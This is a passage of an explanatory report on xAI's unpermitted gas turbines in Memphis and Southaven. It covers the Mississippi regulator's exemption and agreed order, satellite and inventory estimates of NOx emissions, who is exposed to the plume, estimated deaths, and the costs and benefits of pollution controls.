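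xAI's lawyer, Daniel Van Snow, called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud". Ayliffe agreed that it was ambiguous, but said the EPA had told the department in several discussions that such turbines needed no permit, the Tri-State Defender reported. The board voted 6–1 to dismiss the appeal as moot, meaning that the turbines' removal had left nothing to decide. Amanda Garcia, a lawyer for the groups, objected that it had not considered the law.

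Mootness was a reasonable ground for not ordering xAI to remove turbines that were already gone. It was a less convincing answer to the challenge to the permit, which was still in force. The department had classified that permit based on what counted as a source in July. The ruling also means a company could run turbines for a year and remove them before the board decided whether it needed a permit.

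A month later the EPA's new turbine standards contradicted the advice Ayliffe described, unless EPA staff had been talking about operating permits. The NAACP (2026) says the groups wrote to the board again, asking it to make the department change its policy. The Daily Memphian's *While board finds xAI’s air emissions permit valid, they were skeptical* (2025) reports that board members had been sceptical of the turbines at the hearing and that a change of policy was possible.

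### The threatened lawsuit and the operating permit

The NAACP could have sued over Colossus 1 once the 60-day notice period ended in mid-August 2025, but it apparently never did. WREG reported in July that the groups had filed suit, when they had only given notice.

According to xAI, the temporary turbines were gone by August. The NAACP might still have been able to sue, because the Clean Air Act allows lawsuits over repeated past violations, but it could no longer have won what it most wanted, an order to switch the turbines off. The lawsuit it filed in April 2026 was about Southaven instead.

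Meanwhile, xAI was seeking to keep its permitted turbines beyond January 2027. The Shelby County Health Department announced in its *Public Notice* (2026), dated 7 April, that CTC Property had asked to convert the construction permit into an operating permit and to reduce the number of turbines from 15 to 12. That would leave about 198 megawatts. The new permit would also include the EPA's January 2026 standards, but their NOx limits are much looser than the existing permit's 2 ppm.

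The department expected no significant effect on air quality and said it intended to issue the permit after 30 days of public comment. It's unclear whether the department has issued it. If it has, xAI can keep running the 12 turbines after the January expiry date.

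## The Mississippi regulator and the Southaven plant

On 25 July 2025, ten days after Brent Mayo told the Rotary Club that xAI was copying its approach to power, xAI emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about running gas turbines in Southaven. Four days later the department agreed in a letter that the turbines needed no permit. xAI brought in the first three on 1 August. It had the Mississippi letter before it started, whereas it had run turbines in Memphis for about a year before the regulator there put its legal reasons in writing.

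### Why the plant is in Mississippi

The turbines stand about a mile south of the Tennessee line, close enough to supply Colossus 2 by cable but under Mississippi's air regulator.

Shelby County had become a difficult place to run turbines. It had just required SCR on all 15 permitted turbines at Colossus 1, and environmental groups had appealed against that permit nine days before xAI's email. It's unclear whether xAI moved to Mississippi for this reason. The county also exempted temporary turbines, so the rules on paper were no looser across the state line. The Southaven site had practical attractions too. Qiang and colleagues place a gas-fired TVA power station about 1.5 kilometres away, which suggests that gas pipelines were already close by.

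The arrangement separated the regulator from many of the people affected, because much of the exhaust drifts north into Memphis.

### The letter of 29 July 2025

Jaricus Whitlock, head of the department's air division, replied to Mayo. *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (Whitlock, 2025) granted the mobile-source exemption as long as each turbine stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months, as xAI said it would. The turbines were to supply power while xAI built a separate, permanent plant.

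Whitlock also implored xAI to minimize emissions of NOx and fine particles, given the existing air quality in DeSoto County, and asked it to report any extra pollution controls. The exemption did not depend on either request.

The letter set no limit on the number of turbines, their hours or their total emissions, and it did not require xAI to report new turbines. Because the 12 months applied to each turbine separately, xAI could keep turbines on the site for much longer than a year by bringing them in at different times, and it did so on a large scale.

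### From 18 turbines to 69

The best record of the fleet is an inventory attached to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement with xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech. It gives the arrival date of every turbine, from which these totals follow:

| Date | Turbines added so far | With SCR | Rated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | 18 | 7 | 405 MW |
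| 18 December 2025 | 26 | 13 | 559 MW |
| 6 January 2026 | 27 | 14 | 576 MW |
| 27 March 2026 | 34 | 14 | 786 MW |
| 28 April 2026 | 43 | 14 | 1,041 MW |
| 9 May 2026 | 58 | 14 | 1,461 MW |
| 10 June 2026 | 60 | 14 | 1,506 MW |
| 15 July 2026 | 69 | 14 | 1,776 MW |

The NAACP's lawsuit dates the arrival of the first 27 turbines to between August and December 2025, but the last of them arrived on 6 January. When the state amended the order in September, it listed one turbine as never delivered, according to Qiang and colleagues, so the fleet peaked at 68, not 69.

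xAI fitted SCR to half of the first 27 turbines and to none that came later. By July the units with SCR made up 13% of the rated capacity. The others reduce NOx by injecting purified water into the flame, which lowers its temperature. This removes much less than SCR does.

The public counts fell behind as more turbines arrived. xAI acknowledged 27 in January 2026, which was correct at the time. When the NAACP asked the court for an injunction on 6 May, it knew of 33, but the inventory lists 54 by that day. A week later, Mississippi Today's *xAI now has 46 gas turbines without air permits* reported the department's count. xAI had passed 46 on 2 May and reached 58 by 9 May, so the department's count was about a dozen short.

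The next count, 59 unpermitted turbines, most of them in Southaven, came from emails between regulators and xAI's consultants that Reuters obtained. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the figure on 14 July. The count matches the 10 June inventory, excluding the turbine that never arrived. xAI had added seven more by 14 July, and two others arrived the next day.

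The department could have kept a current count of the turbines by requiring xAI to report each arrival, but it told Mississippi Today in May that xAI had no duty to do so. Asked whether there was a limit on how many turbines xAI could run without a permit, the department said it was "evaluating the situation" (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*).

xAI did not run the whole fleet at once. Of the 59 turbines on site in June, 52 ran at some point during the month, for an average of 412 hours each out of a possible 720. Qiang and colleagues estimate that they delivered about 445,000 megawatt-hours, assuming that each ran at 80% of its rating. That is an average of roughly 617 megawatts, or about 40% of what the fleet could produce. Some of the rest was probably there for breakdowns and peaks, and some for computing equipment that xAI had yet to switch on.

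### The permit for 41 permanent turbines

While the temporary fleet grew, xAI was applying for a permit for the permanent plant on the same site. The state says the process began about seven months before the permit of 11 March 2026, which puts the start in August 2025, around the time the first trailers arrived.

The department held a public hearing in Southaven on 17 February 2026. The NAACP (2026) said more than 200 residents attended. The hearing lasted three hours and nobody spoke in favour of xAI, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center. The state's Permit Board approved the application on 10 March.

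The opponents objected to how the board arranged the vote as well as to the result. In a statement after the vote, the NAACP (2026) complained that it had received only three business days' notice of the meeting, which was held on an election day nearly three hours from Southaven. The law center called the three weeks between the hearing and the approval "absurdly short". The whole review took seven months, which is less remarkable because the Clean Air Act gives a regulator up to a year, but three weeks left little time to answer residents' comments.

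The permit is much stricter than the letter. It requires SCR and continuous measurement of NOx, and it limits how much ammonia can escape from the SCR equipment. The department left the temporary turbines out of its review because it believed they did not need a construction permit. The hearing where residents commented therefore covered the future plant but not the turbines already running beside it.

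The department's ozone planning had a similar gap. Its November 2025 draft plan for keeping DeSoto County within an ozone limit covers emissions through 2036, but Qiang and colleagues found that it omitted the temporary fleet. Four months earlier, Whitlock had cited the county's air quality as a reason for caution.

On 9 April the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) appealed against the permit on behalf of the NAACP, the Safe and Sound Coalition, and Young, Gifted & Green. They argued that xAI's application relied on faulty data that understated the pollution. The board took evidence on 9 and 10 November and upheld its decision, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

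The temporary fleet kept growing after the permit was issued. According to the inventory, xAI added 42 turbines with a combined rating of 1,200 megawatts between 24 March and 15 July 2026. The permit covers 41 permanent turbines with about the same total capacity. While it waited for those, xAI brought in about as much capacity on trailers, without the SCR that the permit requires.

The overlap occurred because Colossus 2 was expanding quickly and the permanent turbines were late. xAI told the department that supply-chain problems had delayed some of them, and it asked to keep temporary units running past their 12 months until it could build the replacements.

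### The agreed order of July 2026

The first three turbines were due to reach 12 months on site at the start of August 2026. On 30 July, the state signed Agreed Order 7739-26 with MZX Tech. An agreed order sets conditions without a trial. Regulators often use one to settle a violation, but here both sides agreed that running the turbines without permits "has not violated Mississippi air permitting requirements" and would not violate them in future if xAI kept to the terms.

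xAI therefore admitted nothing and paid no penalty. It did accept several obligations:

- It would add no more mobile turbines after 15 July 2026.
- It would stop each turbine by a date listed in the inventory.
- It would keep using the pollution controls already on each turbine.
- It would report every two weeks which turbines it had shut down.
- It would start emissions tests on the 14 turbines with SCR within 60 days, then monitor their temperature and pressure continuously.

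If xAI breaks one of these terms for a particular turbine, that turbine immediately loses its exemption and needs a permit as a stationary source. The threat is credible because xAI would have agreed in advance that the turbine was no longer mobile. The ban on new units restricted xAI less because it took effect on the day the last two turbines arrived, after xAI had brought in nine in a week.

The order allowed 13 of the 14 turbines with SCR to run until 31 December 2026. The remaining one had arrived in January, so its 12 months already covered that date. The first three turbines gained five months, for a total of 17, while three that had arrived in early December gained less than a month.

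The department justified the extension partly by saying that these turbines could meet the permanent plant's emission limits. That was a sensible reason to prefer them over the rest of the fleet, but it has little to do with whether they are mobile sources. Under the 2025 letter, that depended on the trailer and the 12-month limit, and a turbine on site for 17 months exceeds the limit however clean its exhaust is. The department said it was using its "discretion" and told Rozier nothing beyond what was in the order.

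The testing terms also leave out most of the pollution, because they cover only the 14 turbines with SCR. The order does not require SCR on the rest of the fleet, continuous measurement of NOx, or air monitoring in the neighbourhood, and it does not cap the fleet's total emissions. xAI also does not have to run its cleanest turbines first, although much of the fleet was idle at any given time in June.

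xAI presented the agreement as a plan to remove the turbines. In a statement that Rozier quotes, it said it was "rapidly removing" them as it brought permanent power online, and investing in new emission controls for the mobile units. Environmental groups called it permission for another year of illegal pollution, according to the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental groups call out SpaceXAI and MDEQ over agreed order*. Both descriptions fit the schedule. It set the first end dates for a fleet that had grown without any limit, but the last of those dates was almost a year away.

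### The September amendment and the turbines that have stopped

The state amended the order on 11 September 2026. According to Qiang and colleagues, the amendment let two turbines from August 2025 stay until May 2027, and in exchange xAI gave up two that had arrived in May 2026. The swap could not increase net emissions or the number of turbines in use.

The two turbines that gained time do not have SCR, so the reason for the July extensions did not apply to them. They can now stay for about 21 months. The state signed the amendment at least two weeks after their original deadlines. The two turbines that xAI gave up had stopped on 27 August, which suggests that the swap took effect before the state put it in writing.

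Combining the inventory with the amendment gives this schedule for the 68 delivered turbines:

| Deadline to stop | Turbines | With SCR |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| December 2026 | 16 | 14 |
| March to July 2027 | 41 | 0 |

Eleven turbines should therefore have stopped by the end of August. Operating records show that 29 of the 38 turbines without SCR that ran in June had not retired by September, so at least nine had. The other two may be among the turbines that did not run in June.

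If xAI has kept to the schedule, up to 57 turbines may still run in early December 2026, though it may have shut some down early. Stopped turbines may still be in Southaven, because the order sets dates for ending operation but does not require xAI to remove them. Qiang and colleagues, whose records run to 3 October, list some turbines as stopped but still on site.

Every turbine with SCR has to stop by 31 December, but 41 without it may continue into 2027. This is because the deadlines mostly follow the order in which the turbines arrived, and xAI bought or rented its cleanest ones first. Qiang and colleagues calculate that the capacity-weighted average NOx rate of the turbines still authorised will be about 16% higher in January than in December. Total emissions could still fall because there will be fewer turbines.

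The last deadline is 14 July 2027, nearly two years after the first turbine arrived. If Mississippi had applied the 12-month limit to the whole site, the temporary plant would have had to shut down in August 2026.

### The state's reasons

The department has defended its position mainly by citing state authority. A spokesperson told Floodlight, for its thermal drone investigation *'A different set of rules'*, that the turbines were portable units under Mississippi law. The spokesperson said that the EPA's January 2026 rule left permitting decisions to the states, and that nothing in it "altered that determination under Mississippi regulations". This defence does not address the NAACP's point that Mississippi's plan is also federal law.

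After a federal judge rejected the state's reading in October 2026, the department said it took the opinion seriously but was not a party to the case and not bound by the order. Rozier (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* that the department promised to make sure its policies complied with the law once the litigation was over. If the case lasts beyond July 2027, the department will do this only after the last temporary turbine is due to stop.

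The state also had an economic interest in xAI. In January 2026, Governor Tate Reeves announced the company's plan for a $20 billion data centre in Southaven, called MACROHARDRR, and promoted it as the largest private investment in Mississippi's history. That interest gives the state more reason to support the new data centre than the existing turbines, whose electricity goes to Tennessee, where Memphis collects the property tax on Colossus 2. It's hard to tell whether economic interest influenced the department. Neither the 2025 letter nor the agreed order mentions jobs or investment.

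The department has acted against xAI over water permits. At a meeting in July 2026, its staff learned that MZX Tech had started construction on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits that limit polluted runoff. They inspected the land the next day and issued two notices of violation on 10 August. At one property, work appeared to have begun around the start of the year, although the last runoff permit had expired in 2023.

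xAI told investors that the penalties could reach $6.1 million. The maximum is $25,000 a day, so that sum corresponds to 244 days of violations, or 122 days at each of two properties. xAI said it was cooperating and discussing a single agreed order to settle both notices. The case suggests that the department could investigate quickly when it believed that a permit was necessary. With the turbines it had decided in advance that none was, so it had no violation to pursue.

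### Noise and the neighbours

People in Colonial Hills, the neighbourhood beside the plant, often complain about the noise first. Gaffney compares it to a plane that keeps taking off and never leaves. Taylor Logsdon, who bought a house there about 11 years ago, told her that the noise keeps the children up at night. The family pays about $500 a month on its mortgage and doesn't think it could afford to move. Ervin Laws, another resident, told Reuters, "I can’t do anything about it, because he’s got more money than me," meaning Musk.

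Others worry more about the exhaust. Krystal Polk, who has asthma, had planned to retire to a house directly across the street from the turbines. It had been in her family for generations, but she emptied it and gave up the plan, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney found that it did little to muffle the drone. In July 2026 the company said it was spending millions more on walls, silencers and quieter turbines, and that it regularly changed how it ran the plant to reduce noise. The permanent plant may be quieter if that equipment works, but it will keep turbines on the site long after the trailers have gone.

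Neighbours filed their own lawsuit in June 2026, two months after the NAACP's. By mid-October xAI was offering to buy homes near its Southaven sites.

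## How much the turbines polluted and who was exposed

xAI does not publish hourly emissions for the Southaven turbines, so outsiders have to estimate how much they pollute. Two research teams did so for 2026, and their results are equivalent to about 2,100 and 8,400 tons of NOx a year. Even the lower figure is about five times what Mississippi allows from the permanent plant on the same site.

### Estimates on paper

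Environmental groups made the earliest emissions estimates by combining their turbine counts with each model's specifications. These figures show a site's potential to emit, not its actual emissions.

Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, wrote to Musk that the 16 turbines at Colossus 1 in June 2024 could emit hundreds of tons of NOx a year. That would have made the site the third-largest source in Shelby County, ahead of a nearby refinery and power plant. The figure is plausible. A turbine that emits NOx at 25 ppm all year produces 4.1 tons per megawatt, so the site's 105 megawatts at that time would produce about 430 tons. At the same rate, the 421 megawatts on site in April 2025 would produce about 1,700 tons.

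The NAACP puts NOx emissions from the first 27 turbines at Southaven at about 1,700 tons. Earthjustice estimates that the turbines also directly emit up to 180 tons of fine particles a year. The fleet more than doubled after the lawyers made these estimates.

The turbines also emit carbon dioxide. WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, reported that xAI produces more greenhouse gas than any power plant in the region except the Cumberland coal plant, which produced 9.4 million tons in 2023. The next largest, the Shawnee coal plant, produced 5.8 million. This ranking probably relies on xAI's potential emissions. xAI's application for the permanent plant put those at more than 6 million tons a year, according to Floodlight. The temporary fleet's estimated fuel use in June 2026 implies only 3 to 4 million tons a year, which would put xAI behind Shawnee.

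### Air sampling in Memphis

The City of Memphis commissioned air tests in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. Critics, including the Southern Environmental Law Center, objected that the tests left out ozone. The tests also covered only two days. A plume moves with the wind, so a sampler can miss it one day and be in the middle of it the next, which makes two days of clean samples weak evidence about a site that ran turbines for a year.

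Chow (2025), in the TIME investigation *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, concluded more worryingly that Colossus 1 was tied to surges in pollution. The investigation used an analysis of the area's air quality that researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, did at the magazine's request. But surges depend heavily on the weather, and this part of Memphis has several other large sources of pollution.

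Qiang and colleagues later used satellite data to look for pollution from Colossus 1. They found a small rise in NO2 from autumn 2023 to autumn 2024, less than a quarter of the rise they found at Southaven in spring 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the Memphis rise started at zero. The TVA's Allen power plant is only 1.7 kilometres from Colossus 1, and the team did not attribute the rise to xAI. The Memphis turbines may well have polluted the air nearby, but the measurements don't show by how much.

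### What the drone saw

In late January 2026, nearly two weeks after the EPA published its turbine rule, Floodlight filmed the Southaven plant with a thermal drone. Experts who reviewed the images counted 15 of the 27 turbines running. Public records showed that xAI had used at least 18 of them since November.

Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight that the footage showed "a violation of the law". xAI did not respond to repeated requests for comment, and the EPA referred questions about permits to the local authorities.

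The footage is good evidence that xAI was still running turbines without permits, which Mississippi did not dispute. It is much weaker evidence of how much they polluted, because a turbine with SCR looks about as hot as one without it. At the time, 14 of the 27 turbines had SCR and 13 did not, so the 15 in operation included at least one without SCR and possibly all 13. NOx emissions would be roughly ten times higher with all 13 than with only one.

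### Measuring the plume with TEMPO

TEMPO is a NASA instrument on a satellite that stays above the same point on the equator, so it can scan North America every hour of daylight. It measures reflected sunlight at the wavelengths that NO2 absorbs. Scientists use these measurements to calculate the NO2 column, the number of NO2 molecules above each square centimetre of ground. Each pixel covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometres.

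*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used TEMPO to estimate emissions from the Southaven plant. It first compared April to July 2025, before the turbines arrived, with the same months of 2026. The average column within 10 kilometres of the plant rose by 50%, and the peak moved from the Memphis urban area to just north of the plant. Winds were about 15% weaker in 2026, too small a change to explain the rise.

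A before-and-after map can't give an emission rate, so the team went further:

1. They grouped the hourly scans into two-week periods and dropped cloudy scans and those with winds below 3 metres per second.
2. They rotated each remaining scan so that the wind always blew in the same direction. Averaging the rotated scans strengthens the plume and blurs everything else.
3. They subtracted the pattern of NO2 from December 2024 to June 2025, to remove the pollution of Memphis itself.
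4. They added up the NO2 along lines across the plume and multiplied by the wind speed, which gives the amount passing each line per hour.
5. They multiplied by 1.38 to include the nitric oxide that TEMPO cannot see.
6. They tested the method on seven American power plants that measure their own emissions continuously, and corrected for the error.

The correction is large. At the seven plants, the method gave too little NOx by an average factor of 1.78, with a range of 1.44 to 1.89. For Southaven the calculation is:

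489 kg per hour × 1.78 ≈ 870 kg per hour

This is the average from March to mid-August 2026, with a standard error of 165. The team first detected a plume in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms an hour, and the rate reached about 1,250 in August. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines, probably because xAI did not run every new turbine at once.

The short-term limits in the permit for the 41 permanent turbines add up to 47 kilograms an hour. Gauld and colleagues estimate that the plant emitted about 19 times that much (95% confidence interval: 11 to 26). The comparison shows how much more the temporary fleet emitted than Mississippi would allow from a permanent plant of similar size. It doesn't mean that xAI broke the permit, which covers turbines the company had not finished installing.

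TEMPO could not have detected emissions of 47 kilograms an hour with this method, so it can be used to find a plant that pollutes far more than expected, but not to confirm that a clean plant is meeting its limit.

### Comparing Southaven with 655 other places

Qiang and colleagues asked whether the rise at Southaven was unusual and whether the turbines caused it. They published in November 2026, three months after the MIT-led team, and did not cite that team's study.

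Their main measure is the NO2 column within 5 kilometres of the turbines minus the column in similar areas 10 to 20 kilometres away. They matched each TEMPO scan from 2026 with scans from the same date and hour in 2024 and 2025 to remove the usual seasonal pattern. From April to July, the difference grew by an amount equal to 49% of the earlier average column near the site. In August and September, the growth was about 2.4 times as large.

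For the national comparison they used TROPOMI, a European instrument that passes over once a day. They scored Southaven and 655 other urban locations as follows:

score = (2026 value − average for 2020 to 2025) ÷ (usual variation between years + sampling error in 2026)

Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location scored above 1.82. When the researchers scored each earlier year back to 2020 in the same way, the highest result anywhere was 2.68, near Green Bay, Wisconsin, in 2021. A separate search of the contiguous United States, which did not assume where sources were, ranked Southaven first or second in every usable version, and only a wildfire in Colorado ranked above it.

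The score measures how unusual a change is, not the level of pollution. The Southaven site ranked ninth in the country by local NO2 excess, behind cities and industrial centres that have long been polluted.

Several checks point to the turbines as the cause:

- **Timing.** The rise grew with the fleet, and each additional 100 megawatts without SCR came with a measurable increase.
- **Wind.** The extra NO2 lay downwind of the turbines. When the researchers rotated the scans using wind directions from 2024 or 2025 instead of 2026, most of the pattern disappeared.
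- **Distance.** The increase fell by half within about 3.9 kilometres.
- **Nearby power plants.** One TVA plant 1.5 kilometres away would have had to emit about 65 times its reported amount to produce the rise.
- **Construction.** The researchers found no significant rise while xAI was building at the site before the turbines arrived, or at a large data centre under construction in Louisiana.

Any one of these could have another explanation, but it is hard to think of a different source that fits all five.

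### Why the totals differ by a factor of four

Qiang and colleagues did not calculate their emission rate from the satellite data. They built an inventory, turbine by turbine:

emissions = capacity × load × hours of operation × fuel per megawatt-hour × NOx per unit of fuel

The researchers assumed that the turbines ran in April, May and July as they did in June 2026, and again that a running turbine produces 80% of its rated power. They took the NOx rates from permit documents, manufacturers' specifications and the EPA's standard figures. They estimated that the turbines emitted 216 kilograms of NOx an hour, or 162 at 60% load and 269 at 100%.

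| Estimate | Period | NOx, kg per hour | American tons per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits for the permanent plant | Short-term limits, added together | 47 | 450 |
| The NAACP's potential to emit for 27 turbines | Full power all year | 176 | 1,700 |
| Qiang and colleagues, inventory | April to July 2026 | 216 | 2,090 |
| Qiang and colleagues, from gas deliveries | Mid-July to September 2026 | 181 to 309 | 1,750 to 2,980 |
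| Gauld and colleagues, before calibration | March to mid-August 2026 | 489 | 4,720 |
| Gauld and colleagues, after calibration | March to mid-August 2026 | 870 | 8,400 |

The permanent plant's separate annual limits are slightly stricter and add up to about 400 tons for the turbines.

At first sight the two teams seem closer when they express emissions per unit of electricity. Gauld and colleagues give 0.93 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour for turbines without SCR, and Qiang and colleagues give 0.46. But the first figure divides by installed capacity, as though every such turbine ran at full power all the time. The second divides by the electricity the turbines generated, which was about 37% of that maximum. Put on the same basis, the gap is more than fivefold:

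| NOx from turbines without SCR | Gauld and colleagues | Qiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Per megawatt-hour at full use of installed capacity | 0.93 kg | 0.17 kg |
| Per megawatt-hour generated | About 2.5 kg | 0.46 kg |

The 2.5 assumes that the turbines ran as much as the inventory implies.

Adjusting for the different months widens the gap between the satellite estimate and the inventory. The satellite estimate covers March, when the fleet was much smaller, as well as early August, when emissions peaked. On average, xAI had 934 megawatts of turbines without SCR on site in that period, compared with about 1,250 in the months the inventory covers.

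Calibration explains part of the gap between the satellite estimate and the inventory. Without the factor of 1.78, the satellite estimate would be 489 kilograms an hour, still more than twice the inventory. The correction may not transfer exactly to Southaven, because the seven test plants are in remote places, whereas Southaven is on the edge of a large city and needed a different method for removing background pollution. But some upward correction is probably right, since other studies have also found that TEMPO estimates are too low for large power plants.

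The strongest evidence for the lower figure is the gas supply. Qiang and colleagues estimated how much gas the turbines burned from mid-July to September using the deliveries scheduled to the site. They combined this with NOx rates from exhaust tests on similar turbines to get 181 to 309 kilograms an hour. To emit 870 kilograms an hour from the same gas, the turbines would have had to produce roughly three to five times as much NOx per unit of fuel.

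The satellite estimate implies about 2.5 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour, which is difficult to believe. By the EPA's standard figures, a gas turbine with no NOx controls emits about 1.6 kilograms per megawatt-hour, and xAI's turbines without SCR are supposed to control NOx with water injection. Even if all 934 megawatts had run continuously, they would have emitted only about 430 kilograms an hour at the inventory's rate.

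However, the gas check measures only how much fuel the turbines burned, not how cleanly. The NOx rates for the largest group of turbines come from manufacturers' specifications compiled by xAI's consultant. These rates agree with tests on two water-injected units in California, but xAI's units could emit more if the water injection works badly or if they start and stop often. The state's order requires exhaust tests only on the 14 turbines with SCR, so those tests will not show whether the largest group emits more than its specifications state.

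A calculation in the November study also gives some support to the higher figure. Its authors simulated how NO2 from the TVA plant next to the turbines would look from space. That plant emitted about 20.5 kilograms an hour, and its emissions would have had to be 65 times higher to match the observed rise:

20.5 × 65 ≈ 1,330 kg per hour

Qiang and colleagues used this only to rule out the TVA plant, but xAI's turbines are so close to it that similar emissions from them should produce a similar signal. The 1,330 figure is rough because the simulation is simple and covers only 42 days. The figure suggests that the disagreement is mainly between the satellite data and the engineering records, rather than between the two teams.

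The true rate is probably somewhere between 216 and 870 kilograms an hour. Even the low end is several times the permanent plant's limit. In both studies, pollution rose as xAI added turbines. In the inventory, turbines without SCR generated 78% of the electricity and emitted 98% of the NOx.

### Who lives under the plume

Qiang and colleagues defined a hotspot as the area where the NO2 column rose by at least 0.5 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre between April and September 2026. About 116,000 people live there, including 30,000 children and 18,000 people aged 65 or over. Two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines.

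Halving this threshold raises the hotspot's population to about 156,000, and doubling it lowers the population to about 81,000. The share in Tennessee stays close to 65% in each case, though its confidence interval at the main threshold is fairly wide, from 52% to 76%.

| Area | Non-Hispanic Black residents | Residents below the poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspot, Tennessee side | 93% | 31% |
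| Hotspot, Mississippi side | 45% | 19% |
| Shelby County, Tennessee | 52% | 18% |
| DeSoto County, Mississippi | 33% | 10% |

Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method. About 94% of people on the Tennessee side within five miles of the site are Black, according to Stanciuc.

The racial difference in exposure comes from the turbines' location and the wind direction. Qiang and colleagues found no clear link between the share of Black residents and the rise in NO2 among neighbourhoods at a similar distance and in a similar direction from the site, so the data can't show whether race influenced the choice of site.

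A satellite column also doesn't measure the concentration people breathe, because it includes NO2 throughout the lower atmosphere, and the amount near the ground depends on how well the air mixes. Neighbours were probably most exposed on calm days. Surface winds were below 3 metres per second in 37% of the spring observations, but those observations accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. Gauld and colleagues excluded calm conditions because their method needs a steady wind, so their result provides little information about those days.

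### The missing monitors

Regulators have no ground-level NO2 monitor inside the hotspot to show what people near the plant breathe. The nearest recently active monitors are 25 kilometres away in Tennessee and 28 kilometres away in Arkansas. Qiang and colleagues detected no rise in the satellite data over either site, so even a working monitor at those sites would probably have missed the plume.

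The EPA records the researchers used, which run through May, contain no 2026 data from the Tennessee monitor. The only Mississippi monitor with 2026 data was about 530 kilometres from the turbines.

Mississippi's Department of Environmental Quality told Floodlight that it took residents' concerns seriously and that "applicable air quality standards still apply", even though the turbines needed no permit. Without a monitor in the affected area, the department would have difficulty telling whether the air there met the NO2 standard.

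### Deaths from fine particles

Qiang and colleagues estimated how many people die from the nitrate particles that form from the fleet's NOx. They used InMAP, a computer model of how pollution spreads and changes in the atmosphere. For each place, they calculated:

extra deaths = people aged 30 and over × their usual death rate × increase in particles × 0.0058

The last number is the increase in the death rate for each extra microgram of particles per cubic metre of air. It comes from a long-running study of American adults, in which each extra 10 micrograms was associated with a 6% higher risk of death.

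The researchers estimated a total of about 4.4 premature deaths a year across all locations, which they valued at $49 million in 2019 dollars. This is a statistical estimate, so the deaths can't be tied to specific people. It is also uncertain, since other air-quality models gave between 1.5 and 6.0 deaths a year, and using a more recent study of American adults raised the InMAP result to about 8.5.

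All of these figures are based on the inventory's emissions estimate of 216 kilograms an hour. Deaths in the model rise in proportion to emissions, so the satellite estimate of 870 kilograms an hour would give about 18 deaths a year. The totals leave out ozone, the direct effects of NO2 on conditions such as childhood asthma, and the particles the turbines emit directly.

In the main model, 82% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi:

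| Where the deaths occur | Share |
|---|---|
| Tennessee | 35% |
| Mississippi | 18% |
| Other states | 47% |

Only half of the estimated deaths are within about 150 kilometres of the site, because the particles form as the exhaust drifts. People in Southaven and south Memphis have the largest rise in NO2, but most of the estimated deaths are among people who live too far away to see or hear the plant. In a second model, AP4, about 97% of the deaths are outside Mississippi. Higher total emissions from the fleet would not change these shares.

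The permanent plant will also cause some harm. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (February 2026) announced an analysis of the 41 turbines in xAI's application. According to the NAACP, the analysis found that particle pollution could cause $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year, with measurable effects as far away as Germantown and Hernando. The $49 million figure for the temporary fleet covers only particles that form from NOx, which SCR would mostly prevent, so the closeness of the two estimates does not show that SCR makes little difference.

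### Compared with power from the grid

If xAI had drawn the same electricity from the grid, other power stations would have burned more fuel. Qiang and colleagues estimated that the grid would have emitted about 0.18 kilograms of NOx for each extra megawatt-hour, less than half the 0.46 kilograms from xAI's turbines without SCR. NOx from the fleet caused about $10 in health damage per megawatt-hour, compared with less than $3 for NOx from the grid.

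Adding sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles to the comparison makes the turbine fleet and the grid about equally damaging in the main model, at roughly $16 per megawatt-hour. Coal supplies about 28% of the extra grid power and causes nearly all of that power's sulphur dioxide damage. With SCR on every turbine, on-site power would do less damage than the grid in every model the researchers tried.

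The finding that the turbines and the grid would do nearly equal damage depends on the emissions inventory. If the satellite estimate is right, the turbines would do almost three times as much damage as the grid. The harm also falls in different places, because grid power would not have created a hotspot in south Memphis.

### When SCR pays for itself

Fitting SCR to every turbine that lacks it would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths. Running the cleanest turbines first would prevent 20% to 34% in a month like June 2026, with no new equipment.

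Qiang and colleagues compared the cost of SCR with the value of the deaths it would prevent, using 29 of the turbines without it. They assumed that each turbine had SCR from new. The equipment would cost $96.7 million to install and $5.28 million a year to run, and would avoid $23.8 million a year in health damage. Over 30 years, at a discount rate of 7%:

(23.8 × 0.816 × 12.41) ÷ (96.7 + 5.28 × 12.41) ≈ 1.49

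The 12.41 converts 30 annual payments into today's money, and the 0.816 adjusts for the delay between cleaner air and fewer deaths. A result above 1 means the benefits exceed the costs. Leaving out taxes and insurance raises the result to 1.62.

The same equipment looks like a poor investment if the turbines stay only a short time. The right-hand column below scales up the benefits to match the satellite estimate. This assumes that the higher rate applies evenly across these turbines and that SCR costs no more to run, although it would need more ammonia.

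| Period and benefits counted | Ratio with the inventory's emissions | Approximate ratio with the satellite estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year, all states | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| 2 years, all states | 0.33 to 0.34 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 30 years, all states | 1.49 to 1.62 | 6.0 to 6.5 |
| 30 years, Mississippi only | 0.27 to 0.29 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

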